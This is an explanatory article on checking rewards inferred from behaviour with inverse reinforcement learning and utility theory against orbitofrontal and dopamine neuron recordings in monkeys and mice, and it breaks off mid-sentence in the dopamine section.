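# Checking rewards inferred from behavior against dopamine and other neural value signals

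## Why choices alone do not settle what is rewarding, and what brain recordings might add

Reward inference means estimating what an agent finds rewarding from what it does. Economists apply it to purchases and gambles, psychologists to the choices of people and laboratory animals, and machine-learning researchers to the recorded movements of drivers, robots and mice. Since around 2000, neuroscientists have compared such estimates with brain activity, mostly in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC), the part of the frontal lobe above the eyes; the striatum, a deep structure involved in learning and choosing actions; and the neurons that supply the striatum with dopamine, a chemical messenger long studied for its role in learning from reward. They want to know whether the agent computes anything like the estimated reward or the estimate is only a compact description of what the agent tends to do.

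### Reward, value, utility and prediction error

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. At each step the agent is in some state s, takes an action a and ends up in a next state s′. A *reward function* attaches a number to each such step, written r(s, a), and the modeler treats the agent as trying to accumulate that number. Later rewards count for less: each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1. The *value function* gives the total discounted reward to expect from a state onward:

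V(s) = expected sum of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Reward and value often come apart. A bus stop at the end of a working day gives no reward, but it has high value, because the bus goes home. The *reward prediction error* compares what a step brought with what the agent expected:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The reward prediction error is positive when a step turns out better than expected, negative when it turns out worse, and zero when it turns out as expected. Neuroscientists are especially interested in this error because the firing of dopamine neurons resembles it.

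Economists use a *utility function* u(x), a curve that relates the amount of a good to its subjective value, as measured by what the chooser will trade for it. A gamble's expected utility is Σ p·u(x), the sum of each outcome's utility weighted by its probability. If someone prefers a sure 40 dollars to a coin flip for 100, their u(40) is more than half of their u(100).

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) takes observed behavior π and finds a reward r for which π is optimal or nearly optimal. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, listed discovering what reward a natural system optimizes as one use of IRL. Economists had separately developed nearly the same mathematics under the name dynamic discrete choice, as Rawat and Rust (2026) show in their survey of the two fields, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

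In *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018) raised the nematode *C. elegans* at 20°C with plenty of food, then put 80 to 150 worms at a time on a plate with a temperature gradient and tracked them for an hour. From the tracks they estimated a value function over the temperature a worm feels and how fast that temperature is changing. The estimated value peaked at a steady 20°C. In colder places it was higher for worms that were warming up, and in hotter places it was higher for worms that were cooling down. Simulated worms that followed the estimate gathered near 20°C, as the real ones had. The estimate therefore describes the behavior well, but the tracks do not show whether any quantity inside a worm corresponds to it.

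### The circle between choice and value

Early economists such as Bernoulli and Bentham thought that people choose by computing subjective values and comparing them. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* (Shi, Ballesta and colleagues, 2022) explains that this idea is circular, because choices supposedly maximize value, yet behavior offers no measure of value apart from choices. If someone takes an apple, we explain the choice by saying she valued the apple more, but our only evidence that she did is that she took it.

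Economics avoided this circularity by giving up the psychological claim. In standard neoclassical theory, people choose *as if* they maximized a utility function, whether or not they actually compute one. The theory still rules out some behavior, since a person who picks A over B, B over C and C over A fits no utility function. For many purposes, such as recommending routes, we don't need to know whether people compute the function. Rawat and Rust describe an IRL model for Google Maps, with 360 million parameters fitted to 110 million trips, whose recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

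Monkeys that see two juice offers one after the other tend to favor the second. A juice may be worth more to them when it comes second, or its value may stay the same and the bias may arise when they compare the offers, in which case they sometimes choose the drink they value less. Both explanations predict the same choices. Shi and colleagues recorded from neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) and found no order bias in those whose firing follows the value of one offered juice. They found it instead at the stage where other neurons compare the offers, and concluded that the bias is a flaw in comparison.

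The argument has a weakness. Experimenters labeled those neurons "offer value" because their firing tracked values computed from choices, so the argument relies on choices to calibrate a measure that it then uses to correct conclusions drawn from choices. This can be legitimate. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with how warm things felt, and later trusted the readings over touch. But it does assume that the firing means the same thing in the new situation as in the old one.

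### Many rewards fit the same behavior

The circle matters more because behavior does not single out one reward function. A small example shows why. A corridor has two squares, A and B, and a goal at the end. A walker can step forward or stay put. Reaching the goal earns 1 and ends the walk, everything else earns 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. At B, stepping forward is worth 1, while waiting one step and then going is worth 0.9 because the reward arrives a step later. Going therefore beats staying by 0.1.

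Now pay the walker differently. Pick any number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, with zero at the goal, and replace every reward by

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is *potential shaping*. With Φ(B) = 0.5 and Φ = 0 elsewhere, the reward is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for the step from A to B, 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for the step from B to the goal, and 0.45 − 0.5 = −0.05 for staying at B. The last two columns of the table give each move's total value, assuming the walker acts optimally afterwards.

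| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward | Original total | Shaped total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Stay at A | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| B to goal | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Stay at B | 0 | −0.05 | 0.90 | 0.40 |

Going still beats staying by 0.1 at B and by 0.09 at A. The two schemes differ psychologically, since only the goal is rewarding in one, while in the other reaching the halfway square is nearly as good as reaching the goal, and lingering there is mildly unpleasant. No amount of watching the walker in this corridor can show which one is right. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, suggest treating Φ as credit attached to a state, which every path starting there loses. Both options at B lose 0.5, so the difference between them does not change.

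Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that shaping never changes the best behavior. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number does not change it either. Without further assumptions about the environment, any other alteration can change it, even adding the same amount to every reward. If the walker gets an extra 0.2 per step, standing at B forever earns 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2, more than the 1.2 for finishing the walk. For this reason, *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel behavior, warns that constant shifts are harmless only when the length of an episode is controlled.

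Real agents are inconsistent, and this helps the analyst a little. A walker who never errs reveals only which move is better, but one who errs less often when the gap in value is larger also reveals something about the size of that gap. Suppose the walker at B goes forward with probability 1/(1 + e^(−gap/τ)), where τ is the level of noise in the choice. With a gap of 0.1 and τ = 0.1, the probability is 73 percent, and it stays at 73 percent if every reward and τ are multiplied by ten. Because choices cannot separate the scale of reward from the noise, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, follow the usual convention of setting τ to 1 and measuring rewards in the resulting units. Even with τ fixed, shaping can change the rewards without changing the choices. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues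 (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved that unlimited data from such a noisy agent would not remove this ambiguity.

Another reward function in the same family just restates the behavior as a reward, and it shows most clearly how little a perfect fit can mean. The reward for each move is the logarithm of how often the walker makes it, which is −0.31 for going forward at B and −1.31 for staying. Rawat and Rust point out that in the standard model of noisy choice with τ = 1, these rewards always reproduce the observed behavior exactly.

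As long as the environment stays the same, any of these rewards will serve an engineer equally well. But Rawat and Rust point out that rewards which fit the same behavior can predict different behavior once the rules of the environment change. Suppose the shaped rewards are attached to the walker's actions, so that "step forward from A" earns 0.45, and the corridor between A and B is then bricked up. The original reward gives the walker no reason to push at the wall, but under the shaped one each push earns 0.45, so the walker pushes forever. Rawat and Rust also cite a proof that observing an agent in two sufficiently different environments determines its reward up to a constant.

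That proof, like the rest of this mathematics, assumes that the analyst knows how the agent turns rewards into actions. Without that knowledge, the ambiguity is much worse. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) stresses that the same behavior fits many pairs of reward and planning method. A walker who heads for the goal may want to reach it and be planning well, or may want to avoid it and be consistently choosing the wrong actions. A milder version of this problem occurs in ordinary data. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* gives the example of an inferred preference for staying home that actually reflects childcare or the lack of a usable bus.

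### What the recordings measure

Skalse and colleagues also proved that combining two sources of data leaves less ambiguity about the reward than either source alone, if the two are ambiguous in different ways. Brain recordings could therefore add to what choices reveal, provided that their ambiguities differ from those of choices. For instance, whether dopamine recordings can be used to distinguish shaped rewards matters a good deal to work such as *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which compares rewards inferred from mouse behavior with recorded dopamine. Most of the evidence comes from three kinds of recording.

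In single-neuron recording, researchers insert fine electrodes into the brain, usually an animal's, and pick up the electrical spikes of individual cells. The method can distinguish a cell from its neighbors and time its activity precisely, since a spike lasts only about a millisecond. But it samples only a tiny fraction of the cells in a region. Shi and colleagues' main data set, drawn from 241 sessions with two monkeys, contains 517 of the millions of cells in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC).

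Photometry measures dopamine using a protein that glows more brightly when dopamine binds to it. Researchers engineer cells to carry the protein, and an optical fiber collects the light. The signal follows changes over fractions of a second, pooled across a few tenths of a millimeter of tissue near the fiber's tip. It reflects dopamine released at that spot, which is not quite the same as the firing of dopamine neurons. It is also a relative change in brightness, so it gives no absolute amount to compare with a reward of, say, 0.45.

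Functional MRI (fMRI) can be used on healthy people and covers the whole brain, but it captures little detail. It measures the BOLD signal, a change in blood oxygen that peaks about five seconds after the neural activity behind it. A typical scan divides the brain into cubes two or three millimeters wide, each containing hundreds of thousands of neurons or more. Some OFC cells fire more as value rises and others fire less, so their effects on the signal could partly cancel within a cube.

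### Linking hypotheses

These instruments record spikes, light or blood oxygen, not reward or value. To relate a recording to a quantity in a model, a researcher has to assume that the signal stands for that quantity. This assumption is called a *linking hypothesis*, a term from the study of perception, where, as *Neural Decoding and “Inner” Psychophysics* recounts, researchers since Fechner in 1860 have hoped to map mental quantities onto the brain. According to *Linking hypotheses underlying Class A and Class B methods*, nearly all neuroscientists accept a very weak linking hypothesis, that two different perceptions require two different brain states. Studies of reward need a far more specific one that names the cells, the quantity and often the direction of the effect. Some researchers deny that the brain computes value at all, and if they are right, every hypothesis that links a signal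 to value is false.

The corridor example shows why it matters whether dopamine is taken to stand for reward or for prediction error. A walker who knows the corridor well steps from B to the goal and receives a reward of 1. The value of B was also 1, so the prediction error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. Suppose that dopamine does not change at this step. The recording is evidence against the estimate that the goal is worth 1 if dopamine stands for reward, but it is exactly what the estimate predicts if dopamine stands for prediction error. A mismatch is therefore never evidence against the inferred reward alone, because the assumed link between reward and dopamine may be wrong instead. A match is also inconclusive, because a wrong reward and a wrong link can together fit the recording by chance, or the inferred reward and the dopamine signal may both follow some third factor.

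The value of a match between an inferred reward and a neural signal depends partly on whether the researchers estimated the reward without the neural data. If they tuned the model to the recording, they built in part of the agreement. Earlier neural findings can also shape a model less obviously. Yamaguchi and colleagues included the rate of temperature change in their model because earlier studies had shown that a pair of heat-sensing neurons, AFD, encodes it. The choice was sensible, and the model with both temperature and its rate of change predicted unseen movements better than temperature alone. But if someone later found that AFD activity tracked the inferred value, the match would partly reflect the decision to include that variable.

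A match between inferred value and a neural signal could have other causes. Better offers also tend to be bigger, attract more attention and prompt faster movements, and a neuron that tracked any of these would correlate with inferred value. The choices may also not come from computing value at all. Piantadosi and Hayden argued that a chooser who looks only at whichever attribute varies most, and computes no utility, can mimic one who weighs amount against probability. Padoa-Schioppa (2015) replied in *Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice* that this rule fails for choices between apple juice and orange juice, because flavors have no common scale on which to vary. If that is right, a match found with juices rules out this alternative explanation, while a match found with simple gambles does not.

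Finally, we need to know whether changing the signal changes the choices. A signal can track value without influencing choice, much as a speedometer tracks a car's speed without driving the wheels. Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, found cells in the mouse's lateral orbital area that encode the values of offered juices, and then used light to inactivate the area. The relative values of the juices shifted erratically and choices became more variable, so the choices depended on the area. To show that they depended on the value signal in particular, an experimenter would have to push that signal in a known direction and see the choices change as the model predicts.

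## Orbitofrontal neurons in monkeys choosing between juices

In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad, neurobiologists at Harvard Medical School, published recordings from OFC neurons in monkeys choosing between juices. Many laboratories have since used the same approach to compare value inferred from choices with the firing of single neurons.

Padoa-Schioppa (2010), in *Choices, Values and Neurons*, describes the procedure. A monkey fixed its gaze on the center of a screen for 1.5 seconds. Two offers then appeared, one on each side, as groups of colored squares. The color showed which juice the monkey would get, and the number of squares showed how much. After one or two seconds, a signal prompted the monkey to look toward the offer it wanted, and the juice arrived 0.75 seconds later. The amounts, and the side on which each juice appeared, changed unpredictably from trial to trial.

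### Reading an exchange rate from choices

The monkey generally prefers one juice, labeled A, but takes the other, B, if the offer of B is large enough. The *relative value* of A is the ratio of B to A at which the monkey picks each juice half the time. In one session with water as A and low-sugar Kool-Aid as B, a drop of water was worth 4.1 drops of Kool-Aid.

To find this ratio, researchers fit a smooth curve to the choices. Shi and colleagues use a probit model, in which the probability of choosing B is F(X), with

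X = a₀ + a₁ log(q_B/q_A)

Here q_A and q_B are the amounts offered, log is the natural logarithm, and F is the cumulative normal curve, which turns X into a probability and gives 50 percent when X is zero. Suppose the fit gives a₀ = −2.2 and a₁ = 2. When the amounts are equal, X is −2.2 and the monkey picks B about 1 percent of the time. It is indifferent when X is zero, which happens at

q_B/q_A = exp(−a₀/a₁) = exp(1.1) ≈ 3

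So one drop of A is worth three drops of B. If the monkey can have one drop of A or four of B, X is −2.2 + 2 × 1.386 = 0.57, and it takes B about 72 percent of the time. The parameter a₁ measures how sharply choices change around the indifference point. Unlike the noise level τ in the corridor example, a larger a₁ means less noisy choices.

Saying that two drops of A are worth six of B also requires assuming that value rises in proportion to amount. The relative value varies between monkeys, between pairs of juices and from one session to the next, so researchers estimate it each time. This variation helps them interpret the neurons' activity.

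### Three kinds of cell

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found cells whose firing followed one of three variables. An *offer value* cell follows the value of one juice on offer, whichever juice the monkey takes. A *chosen value* cell follows the value of whichever juice the monkey takes. A *chosen juice* cell fires at one rate when the monkey takes juice A and at another when it takes juice B, regardless of the amount. (Padoa-Schioppa and Assad called these taste cells in 2006.) Some of the value cells fire more as value rises, and others fire less.

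Other variables could have explained the firing. A cell that reflected general excitement might follow the total value of the two offers, and a cell involved in comparing them might follow the difference. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad tested both, as well as the value of the rejected offer and numerous other variables. *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, 2011) reports that the three variables above explained the firing of the whole population significantly better than the alternatives. The firing also didn't depend on which side a juice appeared on or which way the monkey had to look to get it, so the values were tied to the juices rather than to places or movements.

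The analyses often count responses, meaning the firing of one cell in one time window, because a cell can carry a signal at one moment of the trial and not at another. Across the 2006 experiment and its successor, Padoa-Schioppa counted 937 offer value responses and 817 chosen value responses. Shi and colleagues' later recordings better show how common such cells are. Of the 1,204 neurons in the sessions they analyzed, 183 were offer value cells, 174 chosen value cells and 160 chosen juice cells, so more than half fell outside all three groups.

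### Value or amount of juice

A chosen value cell might respond only to the amount of juice coming, rather than its value. The table shows how these two explanations differ when one drop of A is worth three of B.

| Offer | Usual choice | Drops received | Value in drops of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A or 2B | A | 1 | 3 |
| 1A or 4B | B | 4 | 4 |
| 2A or 4B | A | 2 | 6 |
| 1A or 6B | B | 6 | 6 |
| 3A or 1B | A | 3 | 9 |

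A cell that follows amount should respond most to six drops of B, whereas a cell that follows value should respond most to three drops of A. To distinguish them, researchers fit one slope to how a cell's firing changes with each extra drop of A the monkey takes, and another slope for B. Dividing the slope for A by the slope for B gives the exchange rate in the cell's firing. This rate is 1 in every session for a cell that follows amount, but for a cell that follows value it should equal the exchange rate in the monkey's choices that day.

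One of Padoa-Schioppa's example cells had a ratio of 3.0, and the monkey's choices in that session gave 3.2. The uncertainty was ±1.4, so this cell alone proves little. But across many cells the two ratios rise and fall together, and Shi and colleagues report that earlier studies could not distinguish them statistically. This agreement is much stronger evidence than a correlation with juice amount would be. The monkey can see how much juice is coming from the number of squares on the screen, but nothing on the screen shows the exchange rate. That rate depends on the monkey, the juices and the day, so whatever drives the cell must be connected to the monkey's preferences.

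The comparison is still not entirely independent of choice, because labeling cells by their fit to choices favors those whose exchange rate is close to the behavioral one. A shift in preference during a session provides a better check. On the page *Orbitofrontal cortex neurons*, Wolfram Schultz, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, describes an experiment in which monkeys chose between bundles that each contained blackcurrant and grape juice. As the monkeys drank, they gave up less and less blackcurrant juice for the same amount of grape juice, which suggests that they were tiring of grape. The firing of OFC neurons shifted in the same way. A cell that followed only the bundles' contents would have kept responding as before, because the bundles had not changed.

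Both results could also come from cells that tracked how eagerly the monkey awaited its drink. Such cells would follow the same exchange rate and shift in the same way as the monkey tired of grape juice.

### Probability, delay and effort

Juices differ in flavor and amount, but real options also differ in other ways, such as how likely a reward is, how long it takes to arrive and how much work it requires. If OFC neurons carry subjective value in general, their firing should reflect these differences too. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai review several experiments that test this. Roesch and Olson found cells in which a larger amount of juice and a longer wait changed firing in opposite directions, as they should if both affect a single value. Wallis and colleagues found that firing depended on the amount of juice, its probability and the physical effort of getting it. In a later choice task, they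 found that firing followed the value implied by the monkeys' trade-offs between amount and delay and between amount and effort. Watson and Platt found the same for monkeys that gave up juice to look at pictures of other monkeys.

Barretto-García, Tu and Padoa-Schioppa (2024), in *Neuronal activity in the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys choosing between three options*, extended earlier two-offer experiments to three offers that varied on three dimensions. An offer's value explained neuronal firing better than its expected quantity did (the amount of juice multiplied by the probability of getting it).

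Early recordings from rats differed from those in monkeys. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai note that separate groups of rat OFC cells responded to the amount of food and to the delay before it, with no sign of a single value combining the two, and that many cells' responses also depended on location. The rat and monkey regions may not correspond anatomically, or the tasks may have been too different to compare. When Kuwabara and colleagues later gave mice a version of the juice task, they found groups of cells similar to those in monkeys, although the mouse cells' responses still depended on where the offers were. The task therefore accounts for some, but not all, of the difference between species.

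### Does the value of a juice depend on the alternative?

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad next tested whether the signal for a juice depends on the other juice on offer, and published the results online in late 2007 and in print in 2008. They offered three juices, A, B and C, in all three pairings and recorded 557 OFC neurons over 124 sessions. A cell that followed the value of C responded to C in the same way whether the alternative was A or B. They named this property *menu invariance*. Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007) illustrates it with a diner whose neurons respond the same way to steak whether the other dish is salmon or lobster.

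Menu invariance matters because a chooser who picks the good with the higher menu-invariant value has *transitive* preferences, meaning that if they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. Values could explain the cycle mentioned earlier, in which someone picks A over B, B over C and C over A, only if the value of at least one good changed with the alternative.

The juice task also allows a stricter test, because it gives exchange rates as well as rankings. If one drop of A is worth two of B, and one drop of B is worth three of C, then one drop of A should be worth six of C. If separately estimated exchange rates agree in this way, that is some evidence that they describe a stable quantity. Menu invariance in the OFC is a possible mechanism for this consistency.

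Evidence from people with brain damage supports this explanation. In a study that Padoa-Schioppa and Cai discuss in their 2011 review, Camille and colleagues found that patients with OFC lesions made intransitive choices between foods more often than comparable people without such damage. But behavioral economists can design choices in which healthy people are reliably intransitive. Either menu invariance fails in those conditions, or something other than the comparison of OFC values determines the choice. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai considered this an open question at the time.

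### Firing rates without a fixed unit

The same cells do change when the range of values changes. People choose between ice creams and between cars, but a neuron's firing rate can only go so high. *Range adaptation* lets a cell use its available firing rates for whatever values are currently on offer. Padoa-Schioppa describes it with the equation

firing rate = c₀ + Δ × V/ΔV

where V is the value of the offer, ΔV is the range of values in the session, c₀ is the baseline rate and Δ is the span of firing rates that the cell uses. Take a cell with a baseline of 5 spikes per second and a span of 10. When values run from 0 to 4, an offer worth 2 produces 10 spikes per second. When they run from 0 to 10, the same offer produces only 7.

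According to Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, some of the adaptation occurs from trial to trial, but full adaptation seemed to need at least 10 to 20 trials. Conen and Padoa-Schioppa later concluded in *Partial adaptation to the value range in the macaque orbitofrontal cortex* (2019) that the cells adapt only partially.

Range adaptation would distort choices if the brain compared raw firing rates. Suppose one drop of A is worth three of B, and the largest offers are two drops of A and six of B. The A cells then reach the middle of their firing range at one drop, and the B cells at three. If the experimenter raises the largest offer of B to twelve drops, the B cells reach the middle of their range only at six. A monkey that compared raw firing rates would now treat one drop of A as worth six of B. In *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions*, Rustichini, Conen and colleagues (2017)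 found that changing the range of offers did not alter the monkeys' preferences. They concluded that the decision circuit corrects for the adaptation.

An OFC firing rate therefore cannot be read directly as an amount of value, because the same rate can stand for different values in different sessions. Choices leave the scale of reward undetermined, and OFC recordings do not supply it either. Ratios between values within a session are safer to compare with an inferred reward, and the slope comparison uses these ratios.

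A cell's link to a particular juice is not fixed either. Padoa-Schioppa's laboratory at Washington University in St. Louis reports that cells associated with one juice in one session became associated with a different juice in another, but each cell kept its role, so an offer value cell remained an offer value cell. This makes it less likely that the cells are simply responding to flavors.

### When neurons and choices disagree

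If OFC firing follows value, it can provide an estimate of value to compare with the one inferred from choices. Shi and colleagues call these *neuronal value* and *behavioral value*, and looked for situations in which they differ. They randomly mixed two kinds of trial so that differences in thirst or satiety could not explain the results. Both offers appeared together in one kind, while in the other they appeared one at a time, for half a second each with a half-second gap between them, and the monkey had to remember both until it could respond.

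One monkey completed 101 sessions and the other 140, averaging 589 trials per session. The monkeys chose less accurately when the offers came one after the other than when they appeared together, meaning that the choice curve was shallower. With sequential offers, they also favored whichever juice came second, the order bias described earlier, and favored the preferred juice A more strongly, especially when A was worth much more than B. Shi and colleagues call this last effect the *preference bias*.

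They attribute the loss of accuracy to valuation itself. When offers came in sequence, offer value cells fired at about the same average rate but over a narrower range, so good and bad offers produced more similar signals. Accuracy also fell further in sessions where the range narrowed more. The evidence is modest, since two statistical tests of the narrowing gave p = 0.02 and p = 0.06, and the correlation with accuracy was between 0.2 and 0.3.

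#### The order bias

In the earlier example, an order bias could add 0.2 to X when B comes second and subtract 0.2 when B comes first. One drop of A would then be worth 2.7 drops of B if A comes first, and 3.3 if A comes second. The same figures would result if each juice were worth about 10 percent more when offered second. In that case, the firing of offer value cells should rise more steeply for second offers. Across 128 such cells, Shi and colleagues found no systematic difference in average firing or range between first and second offers.

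They did find traces of the bias in the other two groups of cells. In 96 chosen value cells, the exchange rate in the firing varied with the order of the juices, and it varied more in sessions with a stronger order bias (correlation between 0.2 and 0.3). But the average neuronal difference was close to zero, even though both monkeys clearly favored second offers. Shi and colleagues say they have no clear interpretation of this.

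The chosen juice cells suggest a mechanism for the order bias. When the first offer is A, cells that signal a choice of B fire less just before B appears, and the more valuable the offer of A, the less they fire. This gives the first offer an advantage. In sessions where the effect was weaker, the monkeys leaned more toward the second offer. The correlation was 0.1 across 295 cells, so the effect accounts for about 1 percent of the variation. The evidence that the order bias arises at the comparison stage is therefore a missing effect in one group of cells and weak effects in two others.

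#### The preference bias

The results for the preference bias are more striking. Shi and colleagues measured the exchange rate in 52 chosen value cells while the second offer was on the screen in sequential trials. This neuronal rate matched the rate implied by the monkeys' choices when offers appeared together, and was lower than the rate implied by their choices in the sequential trials. Noisy recordings can hide an effect, but they are a less likely explanation for this agreement with a separate set of choices.

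Shi and colleagues suggest that the monkeys sometimes had not settled on an offer, or had forgotten their decision, by the time the response targets appeared, and could then fall back on the color of the better juice. Consistent with this, the preference bias was stronger in sessions where the chosen juice cells predicted the eventual choice less well around the time of the second offer. However, the measurement of neuronal value ended at least a second before the monkey could respond, so it can't rule out that the monkey's valuation of A itself rose during that time.

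#### What it takes to call a choice a mistake

Shi and colleagues conclude that both biases reduce the value the monkeys receive. Suppose the neuronal exchange rate is 3 and the monkey can have one drop of A or four of B. Taking A then loses the equivalent of one drop of B. In the order-bias example, the monkey takes A 22 percent of the time when A comes first and 35 percent when it comes second. Averaged over the two orders, it loses that drop on 28.7 percent of trials, compared with 28.3 percent without the bias. An order bias of this size therefore loses the monkey very little value, because it pushes the monkey toward the better offer almost as often as toward the worse one.

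We can call it a mistake only if we assume that the offer value cells represent everything the monkey cares about in an offer. If some other region adds value to second offers, the monkey may be choosing what it values most. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, a recent modeling paper, notes that researchers are still investigating the separate roles of the OFC and neighboring areas. Shi and colleagues say that the assignment of cell groups to stages of the decision needs further confirmation.

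We also have to assume that a given firing rate represents the same value for first and second offers, and that 128 cells were enough to detect a change of perhaps 10 percent. The first assumption could fail because of range adaptation, but it is plausible for offers half a second apart that cover the same range of amounts.

Finally, the verdict is based only on the value of the juice. Remembering and carefully comparing offers may take effort, and avoiding that effort could justify a small bias. Shi and colleagues accept this, but they argue that this effort was not part of the values being compared. On their view, the monkey chose the less valuable drink on some trials, even if a brain that does so is efficient overall.

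The same reasoning applies to *choice hysteresis*, the tendency to repeat the previous choice. Earlier recordings showed this tendency in the baseline firing of chosen juice cells but not in offer value signals. An IRL model fitted only to choices could explain it by adding a reward for repetition, but the recordings suggest that the last decision slightly biased the next comparison toward the same juice.

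### Recordings that complicate the picture

Some later experiments found variables that were not among the original three. Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues (2019), in *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making*, showed monkeys two options in sequence and found that many OFC neurons tracked the difference in value once the second appeared. Value difference was among the variables rejected in 2006, when both offers appeared together. *Neuronal evidence for good-based economic decisions under variable action costs* reports on 786 OFC neurons in two monkeys that chose between juices requiring more or less costly actions. Some cells tracked the value of a particular juice, as before, but others tracked the value of whichever option had the high cost, or whichever had the low cost. The variable a cell represents seems to depend partly on how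 the task distinguishes the options.

Perkins and Rich (2025), in *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, raise a more serious difficulty. They gave each attribute of an option its own visual cue and tracked the monkeys' eyes. OFC neurons followed the value of the attribute that the monkey was attending to, regardless of the option's other attributes. The older juice experiments could not have revealed this, because a monkey looking at a group of colored squares sees flavor and amount together, so both sets of results may be correct. But if Perkins and Rich are right about options with separate cues, a single number for the value of a whole option could predict a monkey's choices well even though its OFC compares the attributes one at a time.

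Evidence for a combined value also comes from outside the OFC, in the amygdala, a region deep in the temporal lobe. Grabenhorst, Schultz and Ferrari-Toniolo (2026), in *Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom*, recorded from amygdala neurons in two monkeys. The continuity axiom is one of the conditions choices must meet for a utility function to describe them. Under this axiom, if a monkey prefers gamble A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C should be exactly as good as B. The researchers used each monkey's choices to find its point of indifference, then showed it the cues for probability and amount without offering a choice. The neurons responded equally to options the monkey had been indifferent between. Since the monkey was not choosing, the signal cannot simply be a by-product of making a decision.

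Looking for an exact match in single neurons may also be a mistake. *Reliable population code for subjective economic value from heterogeneous neuronal signals* applies tests based on the same axiom to the OFC and finds that value signals differ from neuron to neuron but are reliable across the population. A poor match between inferred value and one neuron's activity is therefore weak evidence that the animal does not compute that value.

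Researchers can now examine the circuit itself in mice. In *The Laminar Organization of a Decision Circuit in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, mice choose between juices by smell. The odor identifies the juice, its concentration indicates the amount, and a microscope records the activity of many neurons at once. The Washington University laboratory reports that offer value cells lie mostly in the upper layers of the mouse OFC, while cells that signal the choice and its value lie mostly in layer 5, which is deeper. Upper layers of cortex commonly send signals to deeper ones, so this arrangement fits the idea that offer values feed into the decision. The arrangement is also evidence independent of the choices, because the researchers used choices to label the cells, but the labeling does not determine which layer a cell is in.

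## Dopamine neurons in monkeys choosing between gambles

The exchange rates in the juice experiments rely on the assumption that value rises in proportion to amount. Gambles let researchers measure how it actually rises. Stauffer, Lak and Schultz (2014), in *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, used gambles to work out a utility function for each of two monkeys, then compared its shape with the firing of dopamine neurons in the midbrain.

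Researchers assume that an OFC cell's firing encodes a value but a dopamine neuron's firing encodes a prediction error, so they compare dopamine responses with differences between points on the utility curve.

### Drawing a utility curve from gambles

The monkeys chose between a guaranteed amount of blackcurrant juice and a gamble with even odds of a smaller or a larger amount. Horizontal bars on a screen showed the amounts, which ranged from 0.1 to 1.2 ml. A gamble's *certainty equivalent* is the guaranteed amount that a monkey values as much as the gamble.

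To find the certainty equivalent, a computer started with a random safe offer, raised it whenever the monkey took the gamble and lowered it whenever the monkey took the safe drink. The step size doubled after two identical choices in a row and halved after each switch. After 15 to 20 trials the steps were usually smaller than 0.02 ml, and the average of the last two safe offers gave the certainty equivalent. A monkey could exploit this procedure by gambling to raise the next safe offer. Stauffer and colleagues therefore repeated some measurements with safe offers that did not depend on earlier choices, and found the same attitudes to risk.

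Utility has no natural zero or unit, so the researchers set u(0.1 ml) = 0 and u(1.2 ml) = 1. A 50-50 gamble between those two amounts then has an expected utility of 0.5. On one day its certainty equivalent was 0.76 ml, so u(0.76 ml) = 0.5. A 50-50 gamble between 0.1 and 0.76 ml has an expected utility of 0.25, so its certainty equivalent is the amount with utility 0.25. In the same way, a gamble between 0.76 and 1.2 ml gives the amount with utility 0.75. Repeating these steps gave seven to nine points, and a smooth curve through them gave the utility function for that day. The final curves average 14 days of measurements for one monkey and 15 for the other.

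In both monkeys, the utility curve bent upward for small drinks, ran straight and steep in the middle, and flattened out for large ones. Where the curve bends upward, winning a gamble adds more utility than losing it takes away, so the monkey should seek risk. Both monkeys did with a gamble between 0.1 and 0.4 ml, which they valued above its average of 0.25 ml, but they valued a gamble between 0.9 and 1.2 ml below its average.

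Stauffer and colleagues then used the curves to predict the certainty equivalents of 12 new gambles. Almost any rising curve would predict that gambles with bigger drinks are better, so they removed the part of the prediction that came from average payout. The rest still predicted the monkeys' choices, which means that the bends in the curves helped predict them.

The method assumes that a monkey weights both outcomes of an even gamble equally. Monkeys that gave the better drink more weight would look more risk-seeking at every amount. This could distort the curve, but it could not explain why the same monkeys sought risk with small drinks and avoided it with large ones.

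### Equal surprises and unequal responses

Stauffer and colleagues recorded from the neurons while the monkeys saw one gamble at a time and did not choose, because with two offers on the screen it is unclear what an animal expects. They used three gambles, each with outcomes 0.3 ml apart, so the larger drink was always 0.15 ml above the average payout. Neurons that respond to unexpected juice by the milliliter should respond equally to all three larger drinks. If they respond to unexpected utility, their response should be

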